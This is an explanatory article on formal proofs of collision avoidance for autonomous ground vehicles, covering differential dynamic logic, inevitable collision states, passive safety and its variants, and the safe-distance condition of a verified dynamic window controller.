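# Formal Guarantees of Collision Avoidance by Autonomous Ground Vehicles, and the Meaning of Passive Safety

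## What is a formal proof that a vehicle will not collide?

Formal verification of collision avoidance uses mathematical proof to establish that a ground vehicle under automatic control, such as a household robot or a driverless car, cannot run into things. The proof covers everything that can happen in a mathematical model of the vehicle and its surroundings. Engineers have used the same method on railway control and on ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer, Carnegie Mellon University, 2013) applied it to robots that steer among moving obstacles. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) extended the work to a wider range of robots and safety properties.

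When obstacles can move, proofs usually establish passive safety, which means that no collision happens while the vehicle itself is moving. They do not rule out every collision, because a robot parked in a corner cannot avoid a driver who rams it.

### Tests and proofs

A test runs one version of the software with one set of parameters, on a real robot or in a simulator. Suppose engineers drive a robot at up to 2 m/s through a hundred arrangements of boxes and it touches none of them. Although a single crash would have shown that the system is unsafe, these runs cannot show that it is safe, because speed, position and heading vary continuously and infinitely many other runs remain untested. Platzer (2012) points out in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* that no finite set of tests can cover them all.

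A proof covers all the runs at once, including every speed between zero and the maximum, whatever the maximum happens to be. The price is that these are runs of a model. A test on a real robot has the real floor and the real brakes in it, and a proof has only what somebody wrote down about them. (Simulation pays both prices, since it tries finitely many runs and tries them on a model.)

A proof also requires a more exact definition of failure. Mitsch and colleagues give the example of a test plan that requires a robot "not to collide", which leaves open whether a slow bump counts as a collision. A theorem prover needs a formula. If p is the position of the vehicle and o is the nearest point of an obstacle, "no contact" is written ‖p − o‖ > 0, meaning that the distance between them is greater than zero, so a slow bump violates the formula just as a crash does.

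### Control and motion in one model

A proof that a vehicle will not collide has to cover both its software and its physical motion. Platzer gives the example of a car that follows another, brakes too late and hits it. Braking is the right command at that moment, but no acceleration or braking within the car's physical limits could still prevent the crash. The controller's mistake was to keep accelerating earlier. The program text alone doesn't show that this earlier command was wrong, because the error lies in where the car would be some seconds later, and that depends on physics. The laws of motion alone can't rule out a collision either, since they allow a car to drive into a wall.

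So the proof needs one model that contains both. A hybrid system is a system that combines discrete decisions with continuous motion. For a vehicle it usually takes the form of a loop:

(ctrl; plant)∗

Here "ctrl" is the controller's decision, which sets acceleration and steering. The motion that follows is "plant", the engineers' word for the physical thing under control. The star means that the two steps repeat any number of times. By convention, a decision takes no time in the model, and the time that real sensors and computers need is counted in the motion step. In that step, a clock starts at zero, the vehicle and the obstacles move, and the controller gets its next turn at any point before the clock passes a limit, ε. The tutorial *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) notes that a controller that reacts faster than the limit therefore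 satisfies the same safety properties, with no new proof.

### Reading a hybrid program

Hybrid programs are a small programming language for writing down such models. This line describes a moving obstacle:

v := ∗; ?‖v‖ ≤ V

This line lets the velocity v take any value, then keeps only the cases in which its size is at most V. Velocity has a direction as well as a size, so v stands for a pair of numbers, and ‖v‖ is the obstacle's speed. The semicolon means "then". Since the line sits inside the loop, the obstacle picks a new velocity in every cycle. It can switch instantly from full speed north to full speed south, which no pedestrian or lorry can do. This assumption keeps the model simple and doesn't weaken the proof, because a vehicle that is safe against such an obstacle is also safe against any obstacle with the same speed limit that changes velocity more gradually.

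The star in "v := ∗" is a nondeterministic choice. The model attaches no probabilities to the options, and the proof has to succeed for each. The symbol ∪ does the same for a choice between two programs, so "α ∪ β" means that either α or β runs. Modellers use these operators where they don't know what somebody else will do, but also deliberately for their own vehicle. The robot controller of Mitsch and colleagues may brake at any time, stay stopped if it is already stationary, or accelerate along a new curve if the distance to obstacles is large enough. Real software will choose between curves by criteria such as reaching a goal quickly, but the proof doesn't depend on those criteria. The same safety result holds for any planning method that makes only permitted choices, provided that the vehicle moves as the model assumes.

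The question mark is a test. It resembles an "if" in ordinary programming, but a run that fails the test is excluded from the proof. Quesel and colleagues therefore advise that a test should fail only where the real system could not have gone that way. If nothing can pass a test, for example, no runs are left, and "every run is safe" is vacuously true. A test can express either an assumption about the world or a requirement on the controller. In the obstacle's line, "?‖v‖ ≤ V" is an assumption, and the model excludes a cyclist who rides faster than V. In the controller, the test for sufficient distance is a requirement, because the real software must not accelerate when the distance is too short.

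Motion comes in as differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes. For a vehicle on a straight road with speed s and acceleration a, they are

p′ = s, s′ = a & s ≥ 0

The prime means "rate of change of", so position changes at the rate s and speed at the rate a. The condition after the & must hold throughout the motion. Without it, the model would let a braking car's speed fall below zero, and the car would roll backwards. The motion may last for any length of time the condition permits, including zero.

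### All runs and some run

Differential dynamic logic, dL for short, is a logic for making statements about hybrid programs. Its two characteristic operators are the box and the diamond. If α is a hybrid program and S a condition, then

- [α]S means that S holds after every run of α;
- ⟨α⟩S means that S holds after at least one run of α.

The loop may end after any number of cycles and the motion may stop at any instant, so every moment of a drive is the end of some run. If the condition inside the box holds "after every run", it therefore holds throughout the drive, which rules out a collision partway through, even one from which the vehicle recovers.

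*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) illustrates the difference between the box and diamond operators with a toy example, in which a particle starts at distance 1 from a centre and circles it. In each cycle a controller picks a number u that is zero or negative. With u = 0 the particle keeps its distance, and with a negative u it spirals inwards. The box statement "after every run the particle is within distance 1" is true. The diamond statement "after some run it is within distance ½" is also true, because with u = −1 the particle reaches that distance in about 0.7 time units. The second statement would be false with a box instead of a diamond, because the particle stays at distance 1 if the controller always picks u = 0.

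Safety claims about vehicles use the box, in the form

A → [α]S

If the condition A holds at the start, every run of α ends with S true. (Here A is a condition, not the maximum acceleration, which is often written with the same letter.) The starting condition can contain many assumptions that are easy to overlook. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the example of proving that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height H. The first version of the formula is false because the ball might have been thrown upwards. The claim becomes provable once we assume that the ball starts at rest, gravity pulls downwards, and the ball leaves each bounce at exactly the speed with which it arrived. In the simplest vehicle proofs, the starting condition includes that the vehicle is standing still and touching nothing. If a car is already sliding towards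 a wall one metre away, A is false and the theorem gives no guarantee.

The diamond expresses liveness, meaning that something wanted, such as arrival at a goal, can happen. Mitsch and colleagues also needed it within a safety argument. Their stronger safety property requires that, however the robot has driven, the other party still has at least one way to stop in time. Diamond statements are harder to prove with the available tools. KeYmaera X is the main theorem prover for dL, and *RDFdL* (2026), which connects dL with a format for structured data, describes its support for diamond statements as weak compared with its support for box statements.

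### How the proof goes

A drive may have any number of cycles, so nobody can check them one after another. The way round this is an invariant, a condition J that holds at the start and that every cycle preserves. Loop induction replaces the claim about the whole drive by three smaller ones:

1. A → J: the invariant holds at the start.
2. J → [ctrl; plant]J: if it holds before a cycle, it holds after that cycle.
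3. J → S: wherever it holds, the vehicle is safe.

The safety condition itself usually fails as a choice of J. Quesel and colleagues use the example of a car that must stop at or before a stop sign. If J is "the car has not passed the sign", a car one metre short of the sign at 50 km/h satisfies J but will pass the sign a moment later whatever the controller does, so the second claim is false. A better J is "the car can still stop before the sign". Braking preserves it. Accelerating preserves it only if enough room remains for a full cycle of acceleration and the braking afterwards. The room needed depends on the car's speed and brakes. Trying to prove the second claim therefore shows what the controller has to check. KeYmaera X can search for invariants automatically, but users may also supply one, and a designer who understands why the vehicle is safe often knows one already.

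Within a single cycle, the proof breaks the program into parts. To show that "α ∪ β" is safe, one shows separately that α and β are safe. For the robot, this means separate arguments for braking, standing still and accelerating. Each case ends with a stretch of motion.

On a straight road with constant acceleration, the equations of motion have a simple solution, and the prover can put the solution in their place. On a curve the solution involves sines and cosines, and no algorithm can decide every statement of arithmetic that contains those. A differential invariant avoids the solution altogether. It is loop induction carried over to continuous motion: instead of checking that one cycle preserves a condition, one checks that the direction of change at each point never leads out of it. In the toy example the equations are x′ = ux + y and y′ = −x + uy, and the squared distance from the centre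 is x² + y². Its rate of change is

2x(ux + y) + 2y(−x + uy) = 2u(x² + y²)

Since u is never positive, neither is this expression, so the distance cannot grow and the particle stays within distance 1. The proof does not require calculating the particle's position at any given time.

Mitsch and colleagues take a similar approach to a turning robot. They describe its heading by two numbers, d_x and d_y, instead of an angle, which keeps sines and cosines out of the proof. If ω is the rate of turning, then d_x′ = −ωd_y and d_y′ = ωd_x, so the rate of change of d_x² + d_y² is −2ωd_x d_y + 2ωd_x d_y, which is zero. The heading therefore keeps length 1 throughout the turn.

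The proof eventually reduces to statements about real numbers, built from addition, multiplication, comparison and phrases such as "for all b". Alfred Tarski found a procedure, quantifier elimination, that decides every statement of this kind. In the worst case the work grows doubly exponentially, so a detailed model can produce a statement that is decidable in principle but takes too long to decide in practice. People then simplify by hand before they call the solver. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Mitsch, Patel and colleagues, 2025) shows how much help KeYmaera X needed on eight larger case studies, two of them about robot collision avoidance. It completed five proofs with no help, six with hints such as invariants, and all eight with proof scripts that people had written. The scripted proofs took 7.5 seconds on average to check, not counting the time spent writing the scripts.

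### One proof for many vehicles

The proofs use symbols instead of numbers for quantities such as braking and reaction time. The theorem holds for all values of these symbols that meet mild conditions, for instance that braking is greater than zero. Five of these symbols recur in the ground-robot models.

| Symbol | Meaning | Cautious choice of value |
|---|---|---|
| s | the vehicle's current speed | changes during the drive |
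| A | the vehicle's maximum acceleration | rather too high |
| b | the braking that the vehicle can guarantee | rather too low |
| ε | the longest time until the controller can react again, with sensing, computing and actuator delays included | rather too long |
| V | the obstacles' maximum speed | rather too high |

The same theorem can thus cover a slow cleaning robot and a fast delivery vehicle, if the same equations describe how they move. The symbols also allow for some uncertainty. An operator who doesn't know how well the brakes will grip can use the worst plausible value, and Mitsch and colleagues suggest less conservative values when better information is available, for example when all nearby obstacles are slow. Neither change requires a new proof. The limit ε is needed whatever the other values are, because without it the model would include runs in which the controller never acts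 again.

### A vehicle that does not fit the model

The theorem applies only to a vehicle that fits the model. Mitsch and colleagues write that collisions can never occur "as long as the robot system fits to the ...". The theorem remains true but does not apply if the road is icy and the brakes deliver less than b, the computer stalls for longer than ε, or somebody runs into the road faster than V.

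A prover works only on the model it is given, so it cannot detect whether that model fits a real vehicle. Platzer gives the example of renaming the file that contains the finished bouncing-ball proof from "bouncing-ball.kyx" to "car.kyx". The prover will still accept the proof, but this does not make any car safer. The proof does not even fit real balls, because the model assumes that a ball loses no speed when it bounces, and real balls lose some at every bounce. To find out whether a vehicle fits a model, someone has to observe the vehicle or its software. Ishii did this for the steering and speed controller of Autoware, an open-source driving system, by recording simulated drives and checking them against the assumptions of the verified model.

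## What does passive safety mean?

Car engineers already use "passive safety" for something else, equipment that protects people once a crash happens. The road-safety charity Brake gives seat belts and airbags as examples, and uses "active safety" for technology that prevents the crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Passive Safety (GRSP)*, the United Nations body of that name prepares rules on seat belts, airbags, seating and headrests. An agenda from its parent commission, UNECE (2026), includes child restraints and safety-belt reminders.

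In robotics, passive safety describes how a vehicle moves. The vehicle must brake in time to be stopped when a collision happens. A car engineer would call this braking active safety.

### Why no vehicle can promise that nothing will hit it

The strongest guarantee would be absolute motion safety, meaning that no collision ever happens, whatever anyone else does. Fraichard (2015) explains in *Motion Safety with People* that a robot among people cannot guarantee this. Its planner would have to consider every movement a person could make. The positions a person could occupy by a given time form a reachable set. For a pedestrian who may walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s, this set is a disc with a radius of 2 m after one second and 60 m after half a minute. By then it covers the whole floor of a hall 40 m long and 30 m wide. No spot is certain to stay free, so no plan is certain to avoid contact,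 even standing still.

Absolute safety is attainable under some assumptions, and *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* (Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi, 2012) lists several such results from the 1980s and 1990s. In one, objects move through space at constant velocity, and a robot that is faster than all of them can always avoid them if it does not start in an object's "shadow". In another, obstacles move arbitrarily on a plane, but the robot's top speed has to be a multiple of theirs. Groups of robots that all follow one coordination scheme can also be certain to avoid each other, as long as nothing uncoordinated enters the area. Bouraine and colleagues remark that such assumptions rarely hold in the real world. A delivery robot that moves at walking pace among cyclists, for example, meets none of these conditions.

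A planner can also work with probabilities, and in an article for ERCIM News Fraichard wrote that most if not all self-driving vehicles did so. Probabilities suit a world in which people are unpredictable, but they provide a low risk of collision rather than a guarantee. Fraichard prefers a weaker guarantee that can be proved: "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." However, a vehicle with a small collision probability may well have fewer collisions than a passively safe one, because passive safety doesn't limit how often others run into the vehicle.

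### Inevitable collision states

A vehicle can be doomed before it touches anything. Fraichard and Asama gave this situation a name in *Inevitable collision states* (2004). An inevitable collision state is one from which a collision eventually occurs, no matter what the vehicle does. In symbols, x is such a state if

∀φ ∃t: φ(x, t) is a collision

φ stands for any sequence of commands the vehicle could carry out from now on, and φ(x, t) is the state it reaches after time t. A state includes position, speed and heading. A car heading for a wall five metres away can still avoid it at walking pace, but at 50 km/h the car is in an inevitable collision state.

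In his textbook, LaValle calls the set of all these states the *region of inevitable collision* and notes that it grows with the square of the speed. The region does not include every hopeless situation. For example, a car without a reverse gear in a dead-end alley will never get out, but a collision is not inevitable because the car can stop before the end wall.

A numerical example will be useful for the rest of the section. Suppose a vehicle drives at 10 m/s along a lane too narrow for swerving. It can brake at 5 m/s², it can reverse with the same acceleration, and it reacts without delay. If a parked car blocks the lane, the vehicle needs 10 m to stop, and at any shorter distance a collision is inevitable. Now replace the parked car by a tractor that approaches at a steady 5 m/s and never slows down. Stopping is no longer enough, because the tractor will hit the stopped vehicle. To escape,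 the vehicle must also get up to 5 m/s in reverse. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, gives the distance that this takes, where v and v_b are the two speeds and a_max is the vehicle's greatest acceleration or braking:

(v + v_b)² / 2a_max = 15² / 10 = 22.5 m

### Three criteria for motion safety

Fraichard uses examples of this kind to derive three criteria for deciding on a future motion:

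1. The robot should consider its own dynamics.
2. It should consider how the objects around it will behave in future.
3. It should reason over an infinite time horizon.

A planner that violates criterion 1 would let the vehicle drive at 10 m/s to within 5 m of the parked car, because that position is still free. One that violates criterion 2 would treat the tractor as parked and start braking 10 m away, when 22.5 m was needed.

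Criterion 3 is less obvious. Suppose the tractor is 21 m away. The collision is already inevitable, but if the vehicle brakes fully and then reverses, it will not happen for about 2.2 seconds. A planner with a two-second horizon finds a one-metre gap at the end of it and accepts the plan. Lengthening the horizon does not solve this in general, because other inevitable collisions can be arbitrarily far in the future. Fraichard does allow that a planner can ignore the dynamics of a slow robot, and that a horizon as long as the stopping time is enough where nothing else moves.

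He then examined collision avoidance methods that robots were using in public places and workplaces, and found that each violated at least one criterion. The tour guide Rackham, in a museum in Toulouse, used the Nearness Diagram method, which finds free directions around the robot but treats moving objects as stationary. The tour guides Minerva, Rhino and Robox used the Dynamic Window method, which also treats moving objects as stationary but accounts for the robot's braking distance. (Mitsch and colleagues modelled their robot controller on this method, adding obstacle motion and reaction time.) MAid, an automated wheelchair tested in the concourse of Ulm's railway station, used the Velocity Obstacle method, which predicts how objects move but ignores collisions beyond a time limit, violating criterion 3. Driverless carriers in warehouses and ports stopped for unexpected objects without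 allowing for the objects' motion.

Fraichard reports that the carriers did have collisions, but that the tour guides and the wheelchair had worked in crowds for long periods without noticeable trouble. He conjectures that this was only because the people around them avoided them, and that they could have collided with blind people, but he had no experiment to support this. He shows by analysis that these methods could lead a robot into an inevitable collision, but does not estimate how often that would happen.

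### Where the definitions come from

The term passive safety, in the sense used here, goes back to *Towards Safe Vehicle Navigation in Dynamic Urban Scenarios* (2009), by Maček, Vasquez and colleagues. They were working on SmartTer, a passenger car that the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich had equipped to drive itself. In 2007, two driverless cars had collided at the DARPA Urban Challenge, an American race held among other traffic. The damage was slight, but Maček and colleagues took the collision as a reason to state exactly what their own planner guaranteed and under which conditions.

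A state is passively safe if at least one braking manoeuvre from it brings the vehicle to rest without a collision. If a tractor is approaching from 21 m away, and the vehicle takes two seconds and 10 m to stop, the tractor also covers 10 m in that time, leaving a gap of one metre. The state is therefore passively safe, although a collision is inevitable.

In this example, passive safety requires 20 m and absolute safety 22.5 m. The vehicle needs the extra 2.5 m to pick up speed in reverse. The larger difference is that absolute safety also requires the lane behind the vehicle to stay free forever, because the tractor never stops, whereas for passive safety the planner only needs to look ahead until the vehicle has stopped. In two seconds the pedestrian's disc grows to a radius of 4 m, which leaves most of the hall free, so a planner that found no absolutely safe plan there can find a passively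 safe one.

Maček and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the vehicle's information about its surroundings. Their planner has a map of fixed objects and a predicted path for each moving one, valid for a limited time. It treats the edge of the area it can perceive as an object that might start moving in any direction, up to a maximum speed. If a pedestrian departs from the predicted path, the guarantee no longer applies. The planner also tries only a finite sample of braking manoeuvres, so it can miss one that would have worked. Their published results came from simulation.

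Maček and colleagues also observed that passive safety leaves most collision avoidance to others. It allows a vehicle to drive onto a railway track to reach its goal if the vehicle could stop before a train hit it, even though the train may be unable to stop. For places where others also want to avoid collisions and the planner knows something about how they brake, the researchers propose passive friendly safety. This requires the braking manoeuvre to stay free of collisions until time T_b + T_ob, where T_b is the vehicle's own braking time and T_ob is the longest braking time of any moving object around it.

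### Braking inevitable collision states

Bouraine and colleagues brought passive safety into the theory of inevitable collision states. They also stopped relying on predicted paths and assumed that an obstacle whose future motion is unknown may move in any direction at any speed up to its maximum. The area it could reach is then a growing disc, like the pedestrian's.

A braking inevitable collision state is one in which, whatever braking trajectory the vehicle follows, a collision occurs before it is at rest. In symbols, x is such a state if

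∀u ∃t ∈ [0, t_b): u(x, t) is a collision

Now u stands only for trajectories that end at a standstill, which the vehicle reaches at time t_b. The round bracket excludes t_b from the interval, so contact at the instant of stopping does not count. For a vehicle at rest, t_b is zero and the interval is empty, so the vehicle is always passively safe, even if something is already touching it. This is convenient for proofs, because a vehicle that starts from rest starts in a safe state, and staying at rest is always permitted.

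One of their simulations puts a robot between a wall and an object moving towards the wall. The robot slows down, stops, backs away, and comes to rest beside the wall, where the object hits it seven seconds into the run. The robot was in an inevitable collision state from the beginning, but it was never in a braking inevitable collision state.

A state can also be a braking inevitable collision state without being an inevitable collision state. Suppose a car is travelling at its top speed with a lorry one metre behind it at the same speed. If the road ahead is free and both keep going, they never touch, so the state is not an inevitable collision state. But if the car brakes, the lorry hits it while it is still moving, so the state is a braking inevitable collision state. Passive safety promises less than absolute safety and is usually described as a weaker form of it, but a driver who keeps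 to passive safety must avoid some situations that absolute safety would allow.

The idea is still in use. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) presents a planner for driverless cars whose view is partly blocked. Its fallback is to brake at 5 m/s² until the car stops, starting after one planning cycle of 0.2 seconds. The planner checks this manoeuvre against all the positions that other road users could have reached by the time the car has stopped. From its top speed of 15 m/s, the car stops after 3.2 seconds and 25.5 m, assuming its speed stays constant until braking starts.

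### Passive safety as a formula

In differential dynamic logic, Mitsch and colleagues express passive safety as

s ≠ 0 → ‖p − o‖ > 0

The right-hand side is the "no contact" formula, which must hold only while the vehicle's speed s is not zero. When s is zero, the whole formula is true at any distance from the obstacle, even zero. Static safety, the property for obstacles that never move, is the right-hand side alone.

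The two earlier definitions concern what the vehicle could still do, while this formula concerns the situation at one moment. The car five metres from a wall at 50 km/h satisfies the formula until it touches the wall, although it can no longer brake in time. The difference disappears when the formula is inside a box, because the later contact makes the boxed statement false. The proof then needs the ability to stop in time as its invariant, as in the stop sign example.

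The formula also applies after the first contact, so if a pedestrian leans on a stopped robot, the robot must not drive off. But the models do not include the physics of impact, so an obstacle that reaches the vehicle passes through it, as in the compactor simulation. A real lorry would push a parked car along, perhaps into somebody else, and none of these definitions covers that second collision.

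The two versions of passive friendly safety can require different distances. Suppose an obstacle moves at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², so that T_ob is two seconds. Under the definition of Maček and colleagues, the vehicle must have stopped far enough away that the obstacle would not reach it in another two seconds at full speed, which means 20 m. Mitsch and colleagues require more than V²/(2b_o) + τV, where V is the obstacle's maximum speed, b_o its guaranteed braking and τ its longest reaction time. That is 10 m for braking plus 10 m for each second of reaction. The distances agree if τ is one second, but if the obstacle takes longer to react, the definition of Maček and colleagues leaves it too little room to stop.

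### If everyone is passively safe

Fraichard and his co-authors take passive safety seriously despite its limits because a vehicle can guarantee it even with a poor view and no idea of what others intend. They also point out that no collisions would happen if everything that moves were passively safe.

If every party is passively safe, no two of them can crash. Two parties that collide were apart beforehand, so at least one must have been moving to close the distance. That party was still moving on contact and so was not passively safe. Bouraine and colleagues prove this for two robots that both stay out of braking inevitable collision states. The definitions allow contact only if both parties come to rest at the instant they touch, which would not ordinarily be called a crash.

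Suppose two vehicles approach each other head-on, each travelling at 10 m/s and able to brake at 5 m/s² without delay. Neither can rely on the other to brake, so each allows 10 m for its own two-second stop and 20 m for the distance the other would cover in that time without slowing. Both therefore brake when they are 30 m apart, and each travels 10 m before stopping, which leaves 10 m between them.

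The argument fits a warehouse full of robots built to the same rule much better than it fits traffic. It requires each party to be able to stop before anything else could reach it, even something moving at the highest speed and in the worst direction. Fraichard thinks it reasonable to assume that people also try to avoid collisions. Most people do, but trying does not ensure that they can stop in time. On an ordinary two-lane road, cars pass each other at 25 m/s with perhaps two metres between them. If the oncoming car may swerve at any moment, as obstacles in these models may, no driver on that road is passively safe.

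### Is the moving party always to blame?

Mitsch and colleagues explain their notions of safety in terms of blame. Intuitively, they write, a robot is safe if it can't be to blame for any collision, and if it had stopped, whoever was moving must be at fault. This works well for stationary obstacles, because only the vehicle could have caused the collision. It often doesn't work well for moving obstacles, because the formula includes a speed and a distance but not how the vehicle got to its position.

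A robot that parks on a railway line satisfies passive safety. So does a car that stops suddenly for no reason in front of a car following closely, if it is standing still when the other car hits it. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that passive safety allows a robot to stop in unsafe places, and passive friendly safety is meant to address this.

A vehicle can also break the formula without having done anything wrong. A car that drives steadily in its lane and is struck from behind was moving on contact, so the collision counts against it. In the example with the tractor 21 m away, a vehicle that stops and stays put is hit at 5 m/s. If it uses the remaining moment to back away, it is reversing at about 1.1 m/s when the tractor reaches it, and the impact is at 3.9 m/s. That is the gentler collision, and it is the one that violates passive safety. (The case cannot arise in the models of Mitsch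 and colleagues, where the vehicle never reverses.)

Passive safety is better read as a statement about the vehicle's speed on contact, with blame settled by other means, such as traffic rules. Read that way, it still has some value. If two cars would have met head-on at 10 m/s each but one has stopped, they collide at a relative speed of 10 m/s instead of 20 and have a quarter as much energy to absorb. But stopping makes almost no difference to a robot's collision with an oncoming train.

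Passive orientation safety, which Mitsch and colleagues added in 2017, divides responsibility for avoiding collisions according to what the vehicle can see, so a car doesn't have to stop just because somebody is close behind. The table lists all four notions of safety in the form that Mitsch and colleagues proved. Each also requires the vehicle to brake with a deceleration of at least b and react within ε.

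| Notion | What it promises | What it assumes about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | The vehicle never touches an obstacle. | They never move. |
| Passive safety | The vehicle touches nothing while it is moving. | They move at V or slower. |
| Passive friendly safety | The vehicle touches nothing while it is moving, and it leaves a moving obstacle enough room to brake before reaching it. | They move at V or slower, brake with at least b_o and react within τ. |
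| Passive orientation safety | While it is moving, the vehicle touches no obstacle that it could see when it chose its path, and it can always stop inside the area that it saw. | They move at V or slower. Those out of view are responsible for keeping clear. |

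## How far must a vehicle stay from an obstacle that stands still?

Static safety rules out any contact with a stationary obstacle. To achieve it, a vehicle must keep enough distance to brake to a stop, plus a margin for its reaction delay. For an indoor robot that drives at 1 m/s, accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s², and reacts within 0.05 seconds, the total is about 0.6 m.

### The dynamic window algorithm

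Mitsch and colleagues base their robot controller on the dynamic window algorithm. In *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance*, Fox, Burgard and Thrun (1997) used this algorithm to drive the robot Rhino among people at up to 95 cm/s. Dobrevski and Skočaj (2024), in *Dynamic Adaptive Dynamic Window Approach*, still count it among the most commonly used methods for local navigation, which means steering around nearby obstacles.

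The algorithm repeatedly chooses a forward speed and a turn rate. A robot that holds both constant drives along a circular arc, so each pair corresponds to one arc. The "dynamic window" contains the pairs that the robot can reach within a short time. For example, a robot driving at 0.6 m/s that can change its speed by 1 m/s² can reach forward speeds from 0.35 to 0.85 m/s in a quarter of a second. The algorithm keeps only the pairs in the window that would let the robot stop before the nearest obstacle on the arc, then picks the one with the best score. In *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1996), the score depends on progress towards the goal, speed and distance from obstacles. If no pair is left, the robot stays on its previous arc, where it still has room to brake.

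The safety proof does not depend on the scores, only on the condition for keeping a pair, which for the forward speed s is

s ≤ √(2 · dist · b)

Here dist is the distance to the nearest obstacle along the arc, and b is the braking deceleration. Squaring both sides gives s²/(2b) ≤ dist, so the braking distance must not exceed the distance to the obstacle. A similar condition limits the turn rate.

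Ögren and Leonard (2002), in *A Provably Convergent Dynamic Window Approach to Obstacle Avoidance*, call the algorithm "safe by construction". That is true of a robot that reacts instantly, but, as Mitsch and colleagues point out, the condition does not include reaction time. A robot that drives at 1 m/s towards a wall 0.5 m away and brakes at 1 m/s² just meets the condition. If it starts braking 0.05 seconds late, it travels 5 cm before it begins to slow and hits the wall at about 0.3 m/s.

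Another group had already used the theorem prover Isabelle to show that a C program implements the algorithm correctly, but Mitsch and colleagues note that the group analyzed the robot's motion only with pen and paper.

### How the vehicle moves in the model

The model describes the robot's motion by four equations:

p′ = sd, s′ = a, d′ = ωd⊥, ω′ = a/r & s ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε

The position p and the direction d are pairs of numbers, and d has length 1. Its components d_x and d_y replace the cosine and sine of the heading, which keeps the arithmetic decidable. The equation p′ = sd means that the robot moves in the direction it faces at speed s, and the acceleration a changes that speed. The equation d′ = ωd⊥, where d⊥ is d turned by 90 degrees, rotates the direction at the turn rate ω. The conditions after the & keep the robot from rolling backwards and end the motion after at most ε seconds, by which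 time the controller must run again.

The equation for ω′ keeps the robot on its circle. On a circle of radius r, speed s and turn rate ω satisfy rω = s. A robot driving at 2 m/s on a circle of radius 2 m turns at 1 radian per second, and when it has slowed to 1 m/s it must turn at half a radian per second to stay on the circle. Since r stays fixed until the controller chooses a new curve, the turn rate must change at the rate a/r. A robot that brakes in this model therefore stops on the arc it was already following.

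The vehicle in the model can do less than many real ones. It drives only forwards and never sideways, so that cars, robots with two independently driven wheels and robots that steer all their wheels can follow the same curves. It cannot spin on the spot or drive in a perfectly straight line. Mitsch and colleagues treat a straight drive as a series of very wide arcs, which is roughly what a real robot does when it keeps correcting its drift. The model is more realistic in one respect than the original algorithm, which treats speed as constant between decisions and lets it change instantly at each one.

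The robot is also a single point, so its size is added to the obstacles instead. For a round robot with a radius of 0.3 m, every obstacle grows by 0.3 m on all sides. If the required distance is 0.6 m, the robot's centre must stay at least 0.6 m from the enlarged chair, and therefore 0.9 m from the real one.

Other shapes are harder, because a long robot needs more room when it turns than when it drives straight ahead. Minguez, Montano and Santos-Victor calculated the exact enlargement for a vehicle of any shape that moves on arcs in *Abstracting Vehicle Shape and Kinematic Constraints from Obstacle Avoidance Methods* (2006). They take one point of an obstacle and one point on the robot's edge, find the arc on which the two would meet, and record where the robot would be then. Repeating this for the whole edge and every obstacle point gives the region that the robot's reference point must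 avoid.

This region depends on the robot's current position and heading, so the software must recalculate it in every cycle, which fits awkwardly with a theorem that assumes obstacles never move. It is simpler to treat the robot as a circle large enough to contain it. For a robot 0.8 m long and 0.6 m wide that turns about its centre, the circle has a radius of 0.5 m, which wastes 0.2 m on either side when the robot drives straight through a gap.

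### The controller's three options

In each cycle the controller takes one of three options:

- brake: a := −b
- stay stopped: ?s = 0; a := 0; ω := 0
- accelerate on a new curve: a := A; ω := ∗; ?−Ω ≤ ω ≤ Ω; r := ∗; o := (∗, ∗); ?curve ∧ safe

The robot may brake without first passing a test, so the proof must show that braking is safe in every situation the robot can reach.

The model has a separate option for a stopped robot, which sets its acceleration to zero so that time can pass while it stands still. If a stationary robot braked instead, its speed would have to fall below zero, violating the condition s ≥ 0, so no time could pass in the model.

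To accelerate, the robot chooses any turn rate up to a maximum Ω and a radius that fits it. The formula "curve" is r ≠ 0 ∧ rω = s, which keeps speed, turn rate and radius consistent. "Safe" is the distance test. If it fails, a moving robot has to brake with full force, because this simple controller can only accelerate fully or brake fully. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that this is uncomfortable and later prove a version that can choose any acceleration in between.

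The assignment o := (∗, ∗) puts the obstacle in an arbitrary place so that one obstacle in the model can stand for all the obstacles in a room. Suppose the room contains a chair and a table. In some runs of the model, o is the nearest point of the chair every time the robot accelerates. The theorem rules out a collision in all of these runs, so the robot never hits the chair. The same argument works for the table and for anything else in the room.

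The argument applies only if the real software tests every obstacle, or finds the nearest one and tests that. The model does not include the search for the nearest obstacle, so the proof does not depend on how the software searches. But the proof guarantees nothing about an obstacle that the robot's sensors miss.

### The safe distance, term by term

Suppose the robot is driving straight at the obstacle and brakes immediately. From speed s it needs s/b seconds to stop. Its average speed in that time is s/2, so it travels

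s²/(2b)

This is the braking distance from the original algorithm. Now suppose that the controller has just decided to accelerate and gets no further turn for ε seconds. In that time the robot travels εs + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed s + Aε. Only then does it start to brake, and it needs (s + Aε)²/(2b) to stop. Multiplying this out gives

s²/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εs)

So the robot pays for the late reaction twice. It covers the distance Aε²/2 + εs before it brakes, and because it has gained speed, its braking distance grows by A/b times as much. The test combines all of this:

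‖p − o‖∞ > s²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εs)

The sign ‖·‖∞ denotes a slightly different measure of distance, explained below. For the indoor robot, with s = A = b = 1 and ε = 0.05, the braking distance is 0.5 m. The late reaction adds 2 × (0.00125 + 0.05) = 0.1025 m, so the robot must be more than 0.6025 m from the obstacle. Tracing the motion directly gives the same total, since the robot drives 0.05125 m while it speeds up to 1.05 m/s and then takes 0.55125 m to stop.

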